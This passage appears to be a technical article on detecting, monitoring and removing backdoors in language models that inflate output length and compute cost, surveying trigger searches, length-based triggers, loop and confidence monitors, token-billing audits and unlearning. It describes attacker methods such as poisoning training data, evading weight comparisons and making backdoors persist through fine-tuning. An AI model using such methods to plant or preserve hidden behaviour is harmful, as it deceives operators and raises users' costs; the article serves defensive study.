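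Lelle had more consistent results with a simpler test that puts a set of assorted phrases before the prompts and looks for unusual changes in the answers. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one, and the same threshold worked on the 7B model. It worked because the backdoors responded to more than the exact trigger. An adapter trained on a citation of one RFC, a type of internet standards document, also responded to other RFCs. But with a trigger made of common words, the backdoor responded to nothing else in the set, and the part of the test that looks for a single outlying phrase failed. The same test would be easy to try with response length as the measure. For a length backdoor as broad as the "briefly" one, a few dozen phrases might be enough.

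If the tester has the base model, they can also examine what fine-tuning changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) take the difference between the two models' weights, extract its strongest directions and translate them into ranked lists of words. They tested backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B that gave a fixed reply, worked a topic into answers, complied with harmful requests or took a negative view of one person. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method ranked a word describing the backdoor in the top ten. They say this score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because it requires knowing the right word in advance.

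Length may not have such a word. Even if "detailed" appeared near the top of the list, legitimate fine-tuning on long summaries could be the reason. A second method from the same paper may be more useful, because it ranks words by how strongly the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to them as input. It ranked the trigger first or second when the planted behaviour did not dominate the training data. A control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers ranked the trigger just as high, so a high rank does not show that a word triggers planted behaviour. The list could still be enough for a length test, because the tester could measure the responses to a few dozen of its words instead of all 41,000.

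An attacker can also evade these comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that rearranging the network's hidden units defeated the methods that compare weights, and that extra training to keep the backdoor's words improbable on clean prompts defeated those that compare activations or outputs.

The last approach looks for internal features that many backdoors share. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts to find the features that differed most. They then used these features to train a classifier on one backdoor and tested how well it recognised triggered prompts in models with other backdoors.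 Its average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model.

This method tests prompts rather than models, so it can't detect a backdoor until someone happens to enter the trigger. Finding the shared features also requires a backdoor whose trigger is already known. The backdoors tested changed refusals, labels, tone or advice, but a length backdoor might also activate these features if, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, they represent a general switch from one mode of behaviour to another.

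### When the trigger is not a phrase

A search through words and phrases works only if the trigger is a word or phrase. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead. In their basic attack, a model labels news articles correctly if they are shorter than a set number of tokens, and otherwise gives the label that the attacker chose. The poisoned examples are ordinary articles that reach this length but have the wrong label. With ninety of them, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average, and with more, the success rate approached 100%.

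The models seem to respond to the apparent distance between tokens. Wen and colleagues tested one with a threshold of 90 tokens on articles of 30 to 60 tokens, changing only the position numbers that the model receives. With normal numbering, the model gave the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, which is about how often that label is correct. It gave that label 81.7% of the time with the distances doubled and 100% of the time with them tripled. The words stayed the same, so a filter that looks for suspicious words would find nothing to remove. BAIT did not detect these models either.

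The attacks changed labels, revealed hidden instructions or made the model call a tool. None of them lengthened the output, but the same kind of training data could presumably train a model to give long responses to long inputs. A support chatbot might then become long-winded once a conversation passed 2,000 tokens, and users could easily mistake this for normal behaviour.

Li and colleagues' search would work badly on such a backdoor, because every candidate word it adds lengthens the prompt by about the same small amount. If all the test documents are shorter than the trigger length, no candidate has any effect and the model passes. If they are all longer, every summary is long. The search might then flag the model, since it compares the summaries with the short references, but the phrase it returned would be meaningless.

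Wen and colleagues suggest testing similar inputs at controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes. For a length backdoor, the tester could extend the same set of prompts in steps with ordinary text and plot the average response length at each step. The tester should run the same test on a clean model for comparison, because a clean model's summaries also tend to get longer as the document does.

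How finely to space the test lengths depends on the trigger. Coarse steps will reveal a backdoor that activates above some length if the tests go past that length, so they should include long conversations. In one experiment, a planted tool call appeared in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens and 78% of those above 700. A backdoor meant to activate at only one exact length requires much finer steps, although neighbouring lengths often activate it too.

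Wen and colleagues also made a backdoor that needed both a particular token and a long enough input. A phrase search that used only short prompts would miss this backdoor even if it tried the right token. Searching at several prompt lengths would cover the combination, but each additional length requires another full set of scans.

Writing style and subject matter can also be triggers. *ToxScreen* includes backdoors triggered by the slang of a particular generation and others triggered by any prompt about a certain person. A list of single tokens might include the person's name, but it can't include a style. To test for a style trigger, the tester has to write the same requests in different styles and compare response lengths, using a clean model as the control.

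## Monitoring length and cost while the model is in use

Once a model is in use, users enter many phrases that no tester tried. An operator who logs each request and the length of its response can limit the damage from an unknown trigger and sometimes identify it.

### Caps and budgets

A hard cap on output tokens limits every attack that adds tokens, because the software stops generating at the cap regardless of the probability the model gives the end-of-sequence token. Gu and colleagues point out that a cap doesn't depend on identifying malicious requests, so an attacker can't get past it by disguising a request. Disguised requests can get past detectors, which missed 98.4% to 99.8% of the malicious requests in tests of ReasoningBomb, an attack that uses crafted prompts.

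Caps on output length work best against unbounded drift. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a cap of 2,000 tokens reduces the maximum output charge for a runaway reply from $6.40 to $0.10. The cap also cuts off longer answers that honest users need. But in *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99.7% of responses in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were shorter than 2,000 tokens.

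ShareGPT predates reasoning models, for which a low cap does more harm. The 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 averages about 3,100 tokens on Math-500, and a long BadThink passage would add about 10,000 before the model starts on the problem. A cap of 8,000 would reduce the customer's bill from about 13,000 tokens to 8,000, but they would get no answer, whereas they probably would without the cap.

A cap on output length does almost nothing to stop a 30-token summary from growing to 200 tokens, because any cap that allows ordinary chat is higher than that. The operator could set a 60-token cap just for terse summaries, but it would cut the longer outputs off, probably mid-sentence. It would also cut off normal summaries that needed 70 tokens.

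Per-user budgets limit each user's total usage over many requests, including the repeated calls an agent makes. They work well if the attacker sends the trigger, because the attacker's budget runs out. If honest users send it by accident, their budgets run out instead, so in the online shop the polite customers would lose access first.

An attacker with many accounts can get around individual budgets, and a shared budget can shut out honest users. Gu and colleagues describe a test in which devices sent images they were unsure about to a shared cloud model. During an attack, a shared limit cut the 99th-percentile response time from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also made the system reject 52.1% of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, up from 2.8%.

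### Comparing similar requests

The operator can catch overthinking in short replies by comparing each response with past responses to the same kind of request. If 5% of requests for terse legal summaries contain the trigger, the total bill for these requests rises by only 3.4%, but their average output rises by 29%, from 30 tokens to about 39. A chart of the individual lengths would show a second cluster near 200 tokens. In a chart of all the service's traffic, ordinary chat replies would hide that cluster.

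The baseline should be a median or come from a clean model, because users may have been triggering the backdoor since the first day. If a few per cent of responses are long, they can raise the average considerably but barely affect the median.

Liu and colleagues recommend setting an alert for sudden rises in token use or delay while answers stay correct, then searching the logs for phrases that often accompany long responses. They did not test this advice. The search uses the same calculation as finding words that predict length in training data, but a busy service may log far more examples of the trigger than the attacker planted. Phrases used to request essays and proofs will also rank high, so the operator still needs a clean model to tell which phrases are suspicious.

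Alerts leave users' answers unchanged, but they require the operator to store prompts, which may contain private information. Liu and colleagues also suggest deleting or paraphrasing suspicious phrases. Paraphrasing every prompt would require an extra model call each time and risk changing the prompt's meaning. It could also introduce the trigger, for instance by changing "tersely" to "briefly" in a request to the summarisation model for which "briefly" is a trigger.

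### Detecting loops

Yu and colleagues built a detector for loops, including those in which small details such as file names change between repetitions. They first searched for short, nonsensical prompts that made a model repeat itself until it reached its output limit. Even random eight-token prompts did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat about once in 390 attempts. With a more efficient search, they found 2,388 such prompts for eight models. They then trained a small classifier to recognise loops from a model's activations as it generated text.

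On six open models, the classifier had an accuracy of 95.24%, an F1 score of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. F1 combines the share of loops that the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are real. These figures imply that it found about 86% of the loops and that loops made up about 19% of the test set. Loops are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic. If one response in 1,000 looped, only about 3% of alarms would be real, so an operator who stopped every flagged response would mostly interrupt responses that weren't looping.

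The detector's 2.6% false-positive rate is also almost nine times the share of ShareGPT responses that a 2,000-token cap could cut off. But the detector can stop a loop before it reaches the cap. Acting on an alarm only when the response is already unusually long for its task should prevent many mistaken stops.

The detector should work on P-DoS backdoors that make a model repeat text, and perhaps on those that make it count, although it was trained on loops caused by nonsensical prompts rather than by poisoning. It is unlikely to detect overthinking that doesn't repeat itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, few defences specifically address reasoning that never ends, and most methods for reducing overthinking are designed to save money in normal use rather than to resist an attacker.

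### Looking for unusually confident text

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step and stops generation when this probability exceeds 99% for ten tokens in a row. The method assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text. With 10,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes through the data, training repeats that text 3,000 times but each clean response only three times, so the model learns to reproduce the attacker's text with near certainty.

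In tests on three open models with backdoors that produced a fixed computer command, ConfGuard detected an average of 94% to 99.8% of triggered outputs, depending on the model and dataset. It also flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of clean outputs and added about 0.4% to the response time.

*DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports more false alarms for ConfGuard on general instructions. ConfGuard flagged 15% to 35% of clean prompts, because a clean model can also be very confident, for example when stating a well-known fact. DualSentinel's method looks for a run of tokens with very little uncertainty, then repeats the request with an instruction to rephrase it. Planted text should appear both times, unlike a confident but legitimate answer. On the same data, this reduced false alarms to an average of 13% for Llama-2 models and 5% for Qwen2.5 models, still well above the near-zero rate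 the paper claims.

If an efficiency backdoor has no fixed text to produce, there is little reason to expect ConfGuard's signal. Neither study tested such backdoors, but their designs suggest the following:

- **Long summaries.** ConfGuard should miss these, because each poisoned summary belongs to a different document and the model sees it only a few times.
- **BadReasoner.** The extra checks depend on the question, and stock openings such as "Let's double-check" are shorter than ten tokens. ConfGuard would probably miss this backdoor too.
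- **BadThink.** The signal should appear if all the poisoned traces share one passage. With 150 poisoned examples and three passes through the data, the model would see it 450 times. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model was very likely to reproduce text that it had seen 359 times.
- **P-DoS.** A loop becomes more predictable as it continues, so it should set off the monitor whether or not a backdoor caused it.

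Long responses are also more likely to cause a false alarm. Wang and colleagues limited outputs to 50 tokens. If each 50-token stretch of honest text had an independent 5% chance of setting off the monitor, 64% of honest 1,000-token responses would set it off at least once. An operator who wants to use the method on reasoning traces should first measure its false alarm rate on traces of normal length.

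### Writing style and requests to be brief

Liu and colleagues used a style classifier on BadThink traces. It measures vocabulary variety, word length, the share of common function words, average sentence length, variation in sentence length, and punctuation. It was right 88.89% of the time for the crude version of the attack, which repeats the original reasoning, and 66.67% for the optimised passage. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two scores equal eight ninths and six ninths, so they may come from a test set of only nine traces, in which case they would differ by two traces.

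An operator would find this classifier hard to use. It has to be trained on examples of triggered traces, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger usually doesn't have. If it misjudged a third of clean traces, the real alarms would be hard to pick out from the false ones. Its six features also don't include trace length.

Asking the model to be brief is easier, but it did not stop BadReasoner. Yi and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models to solve problems as concisely as possible. With two copies of the trigger keyword, the five models still averaged 371 to 411 tokens, only 4% to 16% fewer than in the main GSM8K experiment, which appears to have used the same kind of question.

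The experiment does not show that the backdoor is especially resistant to the system prompt, because the prompt did not noticeably shorten responses without the keyword either. These models already reasoned very briefly after fine-tuning, so there may have been little left to cut, or they may have learned to ignore such instructions.

The prompt designed by Peng and colleagues did shorten the output of unmodified reasoning models, so asking for brevity can reduce ordinary costs. But the request doesn't enforce a limit, and it can also remove explanations that honest users wanted.

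### Ordinary overthinking

Clean reasoning models produce so much unnecessary text that a long trace is weak evidence of a backdoor. In *ENTRA*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason with less repetition. Its outputs became 38% shorter on average on three English mathematics datasets and 54% shorter on three Chinese ones, while average accuracy rose slightly. This suggests that more than a third of the original text was unnecessary.

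Cai and colleagues also cite a case in which QwQ-32B used over 900 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?" BadReasoner's backdoored version of the same model averaged fewer tokens, 891, on competition mathematics with two copies of the trigger. An alarm based only on length could therefore flag a clean model on a trivial question and miss a backdoored one on a hard problem.

Incomplete questions can make a clean model's responses much longer. Peng and colleagues tested models on problems that lacked a piece of information needed for the answer. The 14B DeepSeek model averaged 1,552 tokens on incomplete GSM8K problems, compared with 591 on ordinary ones. A user who forgets to include a number can therefore make a clean model's response more than twice its usual length, which is BadThink's threshold for a successful attack. Prompting the model to check for missing information before answering cut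 the average on the incomplete problems to 327 tokens.

### Finding the cause of a long response

An operator can separate a planted trigger from other causes by changing one thing at a time.

1. **Repeat the request.** The operator sends the complete request to the same model several times with the same settings. If the response is usually short, the first one may have been long by chance, although some triggers also work only part of the time.
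2. **Try ordinary prompts.** If these also produce long responses, a software fault is more likely. For example, an update may have stopped the server from recognising the end-of-sequence token. Running the same weights with the previous version of the software can confirm this.
3. **Use a clean model.** If it also gives a long response, removing retrieved pages and tool results one at a time can show whether a decoy or a malicious tool is responsible.
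4. **Replace parts of the prompt.** If only the suspect model's response is long, the operator replaces half the prompt with neutral text and repeats the test, continuing with whichever half keeps the response long. For a short trigger in a 64-word prompt, this takes about six rounds. Replacing words is better than deleting them, because the length of the input can itself be a trigger. If neither half works alone, the trigger may consist of separated words or a style.
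5. **Move the phrase.** The operator adds the suspected trigger to 20 unrelated prompts and compares the response lengths with and without it on both models. A phrase with no effect would make all 20 responses longer only about once in a million tests.

The table shows the results to expect from each cause.

| Cause | Ordinary prompts on the suspect model | Full request on a clean model | Suspected phrase in other prompts |
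|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Normal | Normal | Longer on the suspect model only |
| Hard or incomplete question | Normal | Usually long | Little effect |
| Decoy or malicious tool | Normal | Usually long | Little effect without the decoy or tool |
| Prompt crafted for these weights | Normal | Often normal | Usually little effect |
| Software fault | Long | Normal on working software | Long with or without the phrase |

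If the operator has no clean model, they can use the model from before fine-tuning. Its normal responses may be longer or shorter than the fine-tuned model's, so it is better to compare the percentage change in output length that the phrase causes in each model. Running these tests later on saved requests doesn't affect honest users, but running them on every request would multiply the computing bill.

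### Reasoning that customers cannot see

A customer who can't see the reasoning trace can't check it for loops, irrelevant passages or needless verification. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes one request that used 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's current output price, those tokens would cost about 13 cents.

Research on auditing these bills mostly concerns dishonest providers. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) defines token inflation as increasing the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. A provider could report tokens that the model never generated, or make the model generate useless ones. An efficiency backdoor also makes the model generate useless tokens, so an audit that only confirms the number of tokens would not detect it.

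*CoIn* (2025) describes an audit in which a trusted third party checks the number of hidden tokens and whether their content is meaningful. The audit detected inflated token counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. The content test might catch BadThink's irrelevant passage, but BadReasoner's extra checks would be harder to reject because they concern the question.

PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, estimates how long the hidden reasoning should have been. A bill far above the estimate could be a sign of a backdoor or of ordinary overthinking. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested three recent auditing methods against dishonest providers and found that their evidence could not establish everything the auditors meant to verify. A provider could raise PALACE's estimates by rewriting answers, inserting trigger tokens or poisoning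 the training data it supplied to the auditor. The auditor's own model can therefore have a backdoor that makes an inflated bill look normal.

A customer who trusts the provider's token counts can test a suspected phrase without seeing the reasoning trace, by comparing the reported reasoning tokens for requests with and without the phrase. Response times offer a rough check on the counts. Krupp and colleagues measured 6.7 seconds per thousand output tokens on one service, and at that rate 2,624 extra tokens would add about 18 seconds. If the reported count rises but the response time doesn't, the count may be false. If both rise, the extra tokens are probably real, although a busy server or a deliberate delay could also lengthen the response time. For an open model, the customer can also send the same requests to another company that hosts it and compare the counts.

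## Removing the backdoor and what survives further training

A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so it remains when the operator restarts the server or rewrites the system prompt. Whether it survives further training depends largely on what the new examples contain.

### Two attempts to remove a length backdoor

Yi and colleagues tried to dilute the BadReasoner backdoor with the simplest repair, fine-tuning a backdoored model again on clean data. They used 100 new examples and the same settings that had planted the backdoor. The reasoning traces still grew markedly longer with each added copy of the trigger keyword. They published this result only as a chart, so it is hard to tell how much the effect weakened, if at all.

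Li and colleagues had much more success with unlearning. They inserted the phrase their search had recovered into the prompts of 150 terse and 150 verbose clean examples, left the reference summaries unchanged and lightly fine-tuned the model on these examples. Terse requests were still paired with short summaries and verbose requests with long ones, so the phrase no longer predicted length.

With the real trigger, which a defender would not know, the inflation rate fell from 164–727% to 100–114%, compared with 99.7–106.4% for clean models. The table gives the results for the three-word trigger, averaged over ten models per row.

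| Dataset | Model | Trigger tokens recovered | Inflation before | Inflation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal summaries | Qwen3-0.6B | 26 of 30 | 675.4% | 100.4% |
| Legal summaries | Qwen3-8B | 27 of 30 | 726.8% | 100.9% |
| Legal summaries | Gemma3-1B | 25 of 30 | 671.3% | 112.8% |
| Legal summaries | Gemma3-12B | 24 of 30 | 701.5% | 108.4% |
| News summaries | Qwen3-0.6B | 30 of 30 | 228.8% | 104.3% |
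| News summaries | Qwen3-8B | 25 of 30 | 219.5% | 105.1% |
| News summaries | Gemma3-1B | 25 of 30 | 191.5% | 100.8% |
| News summaries | Gemma3-12B | 30 of 30 | 197.6% | 113.5% |

The recovered phrase does not have to be perfect. Some groups with missing tokens ended with rates close to 100%, while the group with the highest remaining inflation had recovered every token. In that group, the trigger originally added 97.6% to the length of summaries and still added 13.5% after removal, so about 14% of the effect survived. Only about 2% survived for Gemma3-1B on legal summaries, although its final rate was similar.

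These averages could hide a failed repair. A rate of 112.8% could mean that all ten models kept a little of the effect, or that nine lost it completely and one still wrote summaries 2.3 times as long. The averages also include models that the detector missed, which an operator would have had no reason to repair.

The two studies are not directly comparable because they used different tasks, models and poisoning rates. Two-thirds of BadReasoner's training examples were poisoned, compared with 1% of the summarisation data. Li and colleagues also did not fine-tune on the same 300 examples without the recovered phrase, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the phrase, though there is good reason to think it mattered.

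### Why the trigger has to be in the examples

Let L_c be the loss on the new training examples and L_b the loss on poisoned ones, which is low when the backdoor is strong. A small training step of size η moves the weights in the direction that reduces L_c. It changes L_b by about

−η (g_b · g_c),

where g_b and g_c are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the new examples strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, or g_c is close to zero, the backdoor hardly changes. It weakens only if they point in opposing directions.

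Training on clean examples without the trigger may produce almost no gradient against the backdoor. Without the keyword, the backdoored 7B version of BadReasoner averaged 135 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 150 for a clean model, so further clean training had little to correct. That training also did not depend on what the model did when the keyword was present.

Unlearning produces much larger gradients when the training examples include the trigger. Suppose that, after a complete short summary, a poisoned model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.95 without the trigger and 0.01 with it. The gradient on that token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.05 for the ordinary example and 0.99 for the triggered one. The triggered example's gradient is therefore about 20 times as large, and it applies in the context where the model misbehaves.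 A defender who doesn't know the trigger could write such an example only by luck.

An attacker can use the same arithmetic to make a backdoor last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, which searches for trigger tokens that make the gradient on poisoned data point in a similar direction to the gradient on clean data. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for an ordinary trigger of rare tokens. This similarity is only a rough guide to persistence, since the ordinary backdoor weakened during clean training even though its similarity was positive. The researchers measured the gradients only at the model's last layer.

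### How behavioural backdoors survive training

Cui and colleagues planted backdoors that made small models refuse to label film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. The ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 46% to 0% in another and from 87% to 4% in a third. The success rate of the P-Trojan backdoor stayed at 100% in all three. After more training on programming and mathematics, with some clean reviews mixed in, P-Trojan still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

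Those reviews were meant to stop the models from forgetting the original task, but they also protected the backdoor. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, P-Trojan's success rate was 100% with them and 67% without them, while accuracy on reviews was 88% and 81%, respectively. A backdoor can also partly recover. With another kind of optimised trigger, the success rate in the same model fell from 100% to 4% after training on the clean reviews, then rose to 17% after the later training.

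Clean fine-tuning worked much better in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025). Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues trained Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model, to answer one programming question with code that contained a fixed encryption key. After further training on ordinary code, no model produced any part of its key. In the models that had fully memorised a 100-character key, the perplexity of the malicious answer rose from 1.04 to more than 1,000.

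The result contrasts with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors survived safety training. Lin and colleagues suggest that their backdoor was easier to remove because it was unlike the clean data. They also used a stricter definition of success, under which one wrong character in the key counted as a failure. A summary can change every word and still be six times too long, so their result is weak evidence that clean training would remove a length backdoor.

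Training on an unrelated task can leave a backdoor partly working. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt once the input passed a certain length, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. It still revealed the prompt about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so measuring accuracy on the new task would not have exposed the backdoor.

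When the trigger is input length, the defender also has no specific phrase to train the model to ignore. The closest alternative would be to train it on normal responses to prompts of many different lengths. Wen and colleagues tested something similar by adding correctly labelled examples that met the trigger condition to the original poisoned training data. Adding 100 of these examples reduced the success rate of a backdoor tied to one exact length to 78%, but a backdoor that activated above a length threshold still succeeded 95% of the time. Broad triggers may therefore need many more corrective examples.

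These backdoors all produced a fixed refusal, a memorised key or a copied prompt. A length backdoor might last longer than a fixed refusal, because legitimate training on long answers maintains the model's ability to produce the long output the attacker wants, so only the link to the trigger would have to survive. No experiment has tested this, and Liu and colleagues did not set out to measure whether BadThink survives retraining. Survival rates in the behavioural studies range from 0% to 100%, so clean fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor without testing it on the particular model.

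### Removal without knowing the trigger

Other methods try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) tested two of them on Llama-2 models with backdoors that slanted answers on certain topics. CROW fine-tunes the model to make its internal state change more consistently from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers cause unusual jumps. It hardly affected the strongest backdoor. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average negativity of the answers went from 0.37 to 0.39 in one version of the attack and from 0.48 to 0.44 in another, compared with 0.13 for the original model. CROW also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

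CleanGen worked better and largely preserved those scores. It runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. Das and colleagues note that this doubles the computing overhead, so CleanGen makes little sense as a defence against higher computing costs. A defender with a clean model that can do the task could also just use that model.

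Merging a suspect model's weights with those of other models is no safer. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes some backdoors that survive merging and others that activate only afterwards.

### Training the model to be brief

Another option is to train the model to be concise in general. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a length backdoor, but existing attacks give reason to doubt that it would stop the long responses. The BadReasoner models learned to reason very briefly on ordinary prompts from the same dataset that planted the backdoor. The summarisation models learned to write one-sentence summaries from the clean, terse examples that made up 98% of their training data. Both sets of models still gave long responses when the trigger was present.

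Training the model to write shorter responses could hide the backdoor. Suppose a model normally writes 500 tokens, or 2,000 with the trigger, and the training shortens all responses by 40%. The lengths become 300 and 1,200, so the inflation rate is still 400%, but an alarm set at 1,500 tokens no longer goes off. If the training shortens only responses without the trigger, the rate rises to 667%. The defender should therefore compare inflation rates before and after the training, not just average lengths.

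Removal may work better when the trigger is a common word. A large set of everyday prompts with concise replies could include "kindly" or "briefly" many times, and each occurrence would work as an unlearning example. It would probably never include BadThink's unusual trigger phrase.

### Replacing or repairing the model

If the backdoor came with a LoRA adapter, discarding the adapter is the surest remedy. The adapted weights are W + UV, where W is the base model's weights and UV is the adapter's update, so removing UV restores W exactly. This takes almost no computing, but the model also loses any useful skills it gained from the adapter. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the base model, the defender needs a copy of the base model from its original developer. The defender can then run the suspected trigger on that copy to check that the backdoor was not already there.

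The next choice is to retrain from the original base model on screened data. Starting from the backdoored model would repeat the clean fine-tuning that failed on BadReasoner. If the screening catches every poisoned example, the new model should behave like Li and colleagues' clean models. But their attack may have needed only about 23 poisoned examples, so missing that many could bring the backdoor back.

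Retraining can take less GPU time than finding the trigger. The legal dataset has 2,258 examples of about 1,200 tokens each, or 5.4 million tokens over two passes. By a rough estimate, training a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes about an hour on one A100, whereas the published trigger search takes at least 52 hours. Retraining may lose this advantage if the fine-tuning set is very large or the defender doesn't have it.

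Unlearning is the best-supported option for someone who has only the finished model. Once the search has found a phrase, fine-tuning on 300 examples takes little compute. The defender should first try the phrase on a clean model, because unlearning after a false alarm can do damage. If the phrase is an ordinary request such as "extensively", the model will learn to ignore it.

Li and colleagues do not report repairing the "briefly" backdoor, and their formula for building the unlearning examples would not suit it. For that kind of trigger, the formula replaces both "tersely" and "verbosely" with the recovered word, so the same prompt would appear once with a short summary and once with a long one. Pairing the recovered word only with short summaries should avoid this contradiction, but the verbose examples should keep their original wording so that the model can still write at length when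 asked.

When none of these is possible, the operator can contain the backdoor with output caps, budgets and a filter for the trigger. These measures are also sensible while a repair is under way, but they leave the backdoor in place, so the operator has to keep comparing output lengths for as long as the model is in use.

### Checking that the repair worked

A test that uses only the phrase from the unlearning examples is too easy, because the model has just trained on it. The defender should write a few dozen variants of the phrase and keep half of them out of the training. The variants should include parts of the phrase, synonyms, different word orders and different positions in the prompt. For a backdoor like BadReasoner, some should also repeat the keyword several times. If a clean model is available, the defender should compare the two models on each variant.

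The number of prompts matters because a weakened trigger may work only occasionally. If it still works on a share q of prompts, the chance of seeing no long response in n independent tests is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 5%, testing 60 prompts leaves about a 5% chance of missing it. The defender should check the individual lengths as well as the average.

The defender should also test ordinary requests to check that terse ones still get short answers, verbose ones still get long answers, and accuracy has not fallen. Running the trigger search again on the repaired model may reveal a second trigger that the first search missed. Since Cui and colleagues saw one backdoor partly return, the defender should repeat the tests after every later round of fine-tuning.
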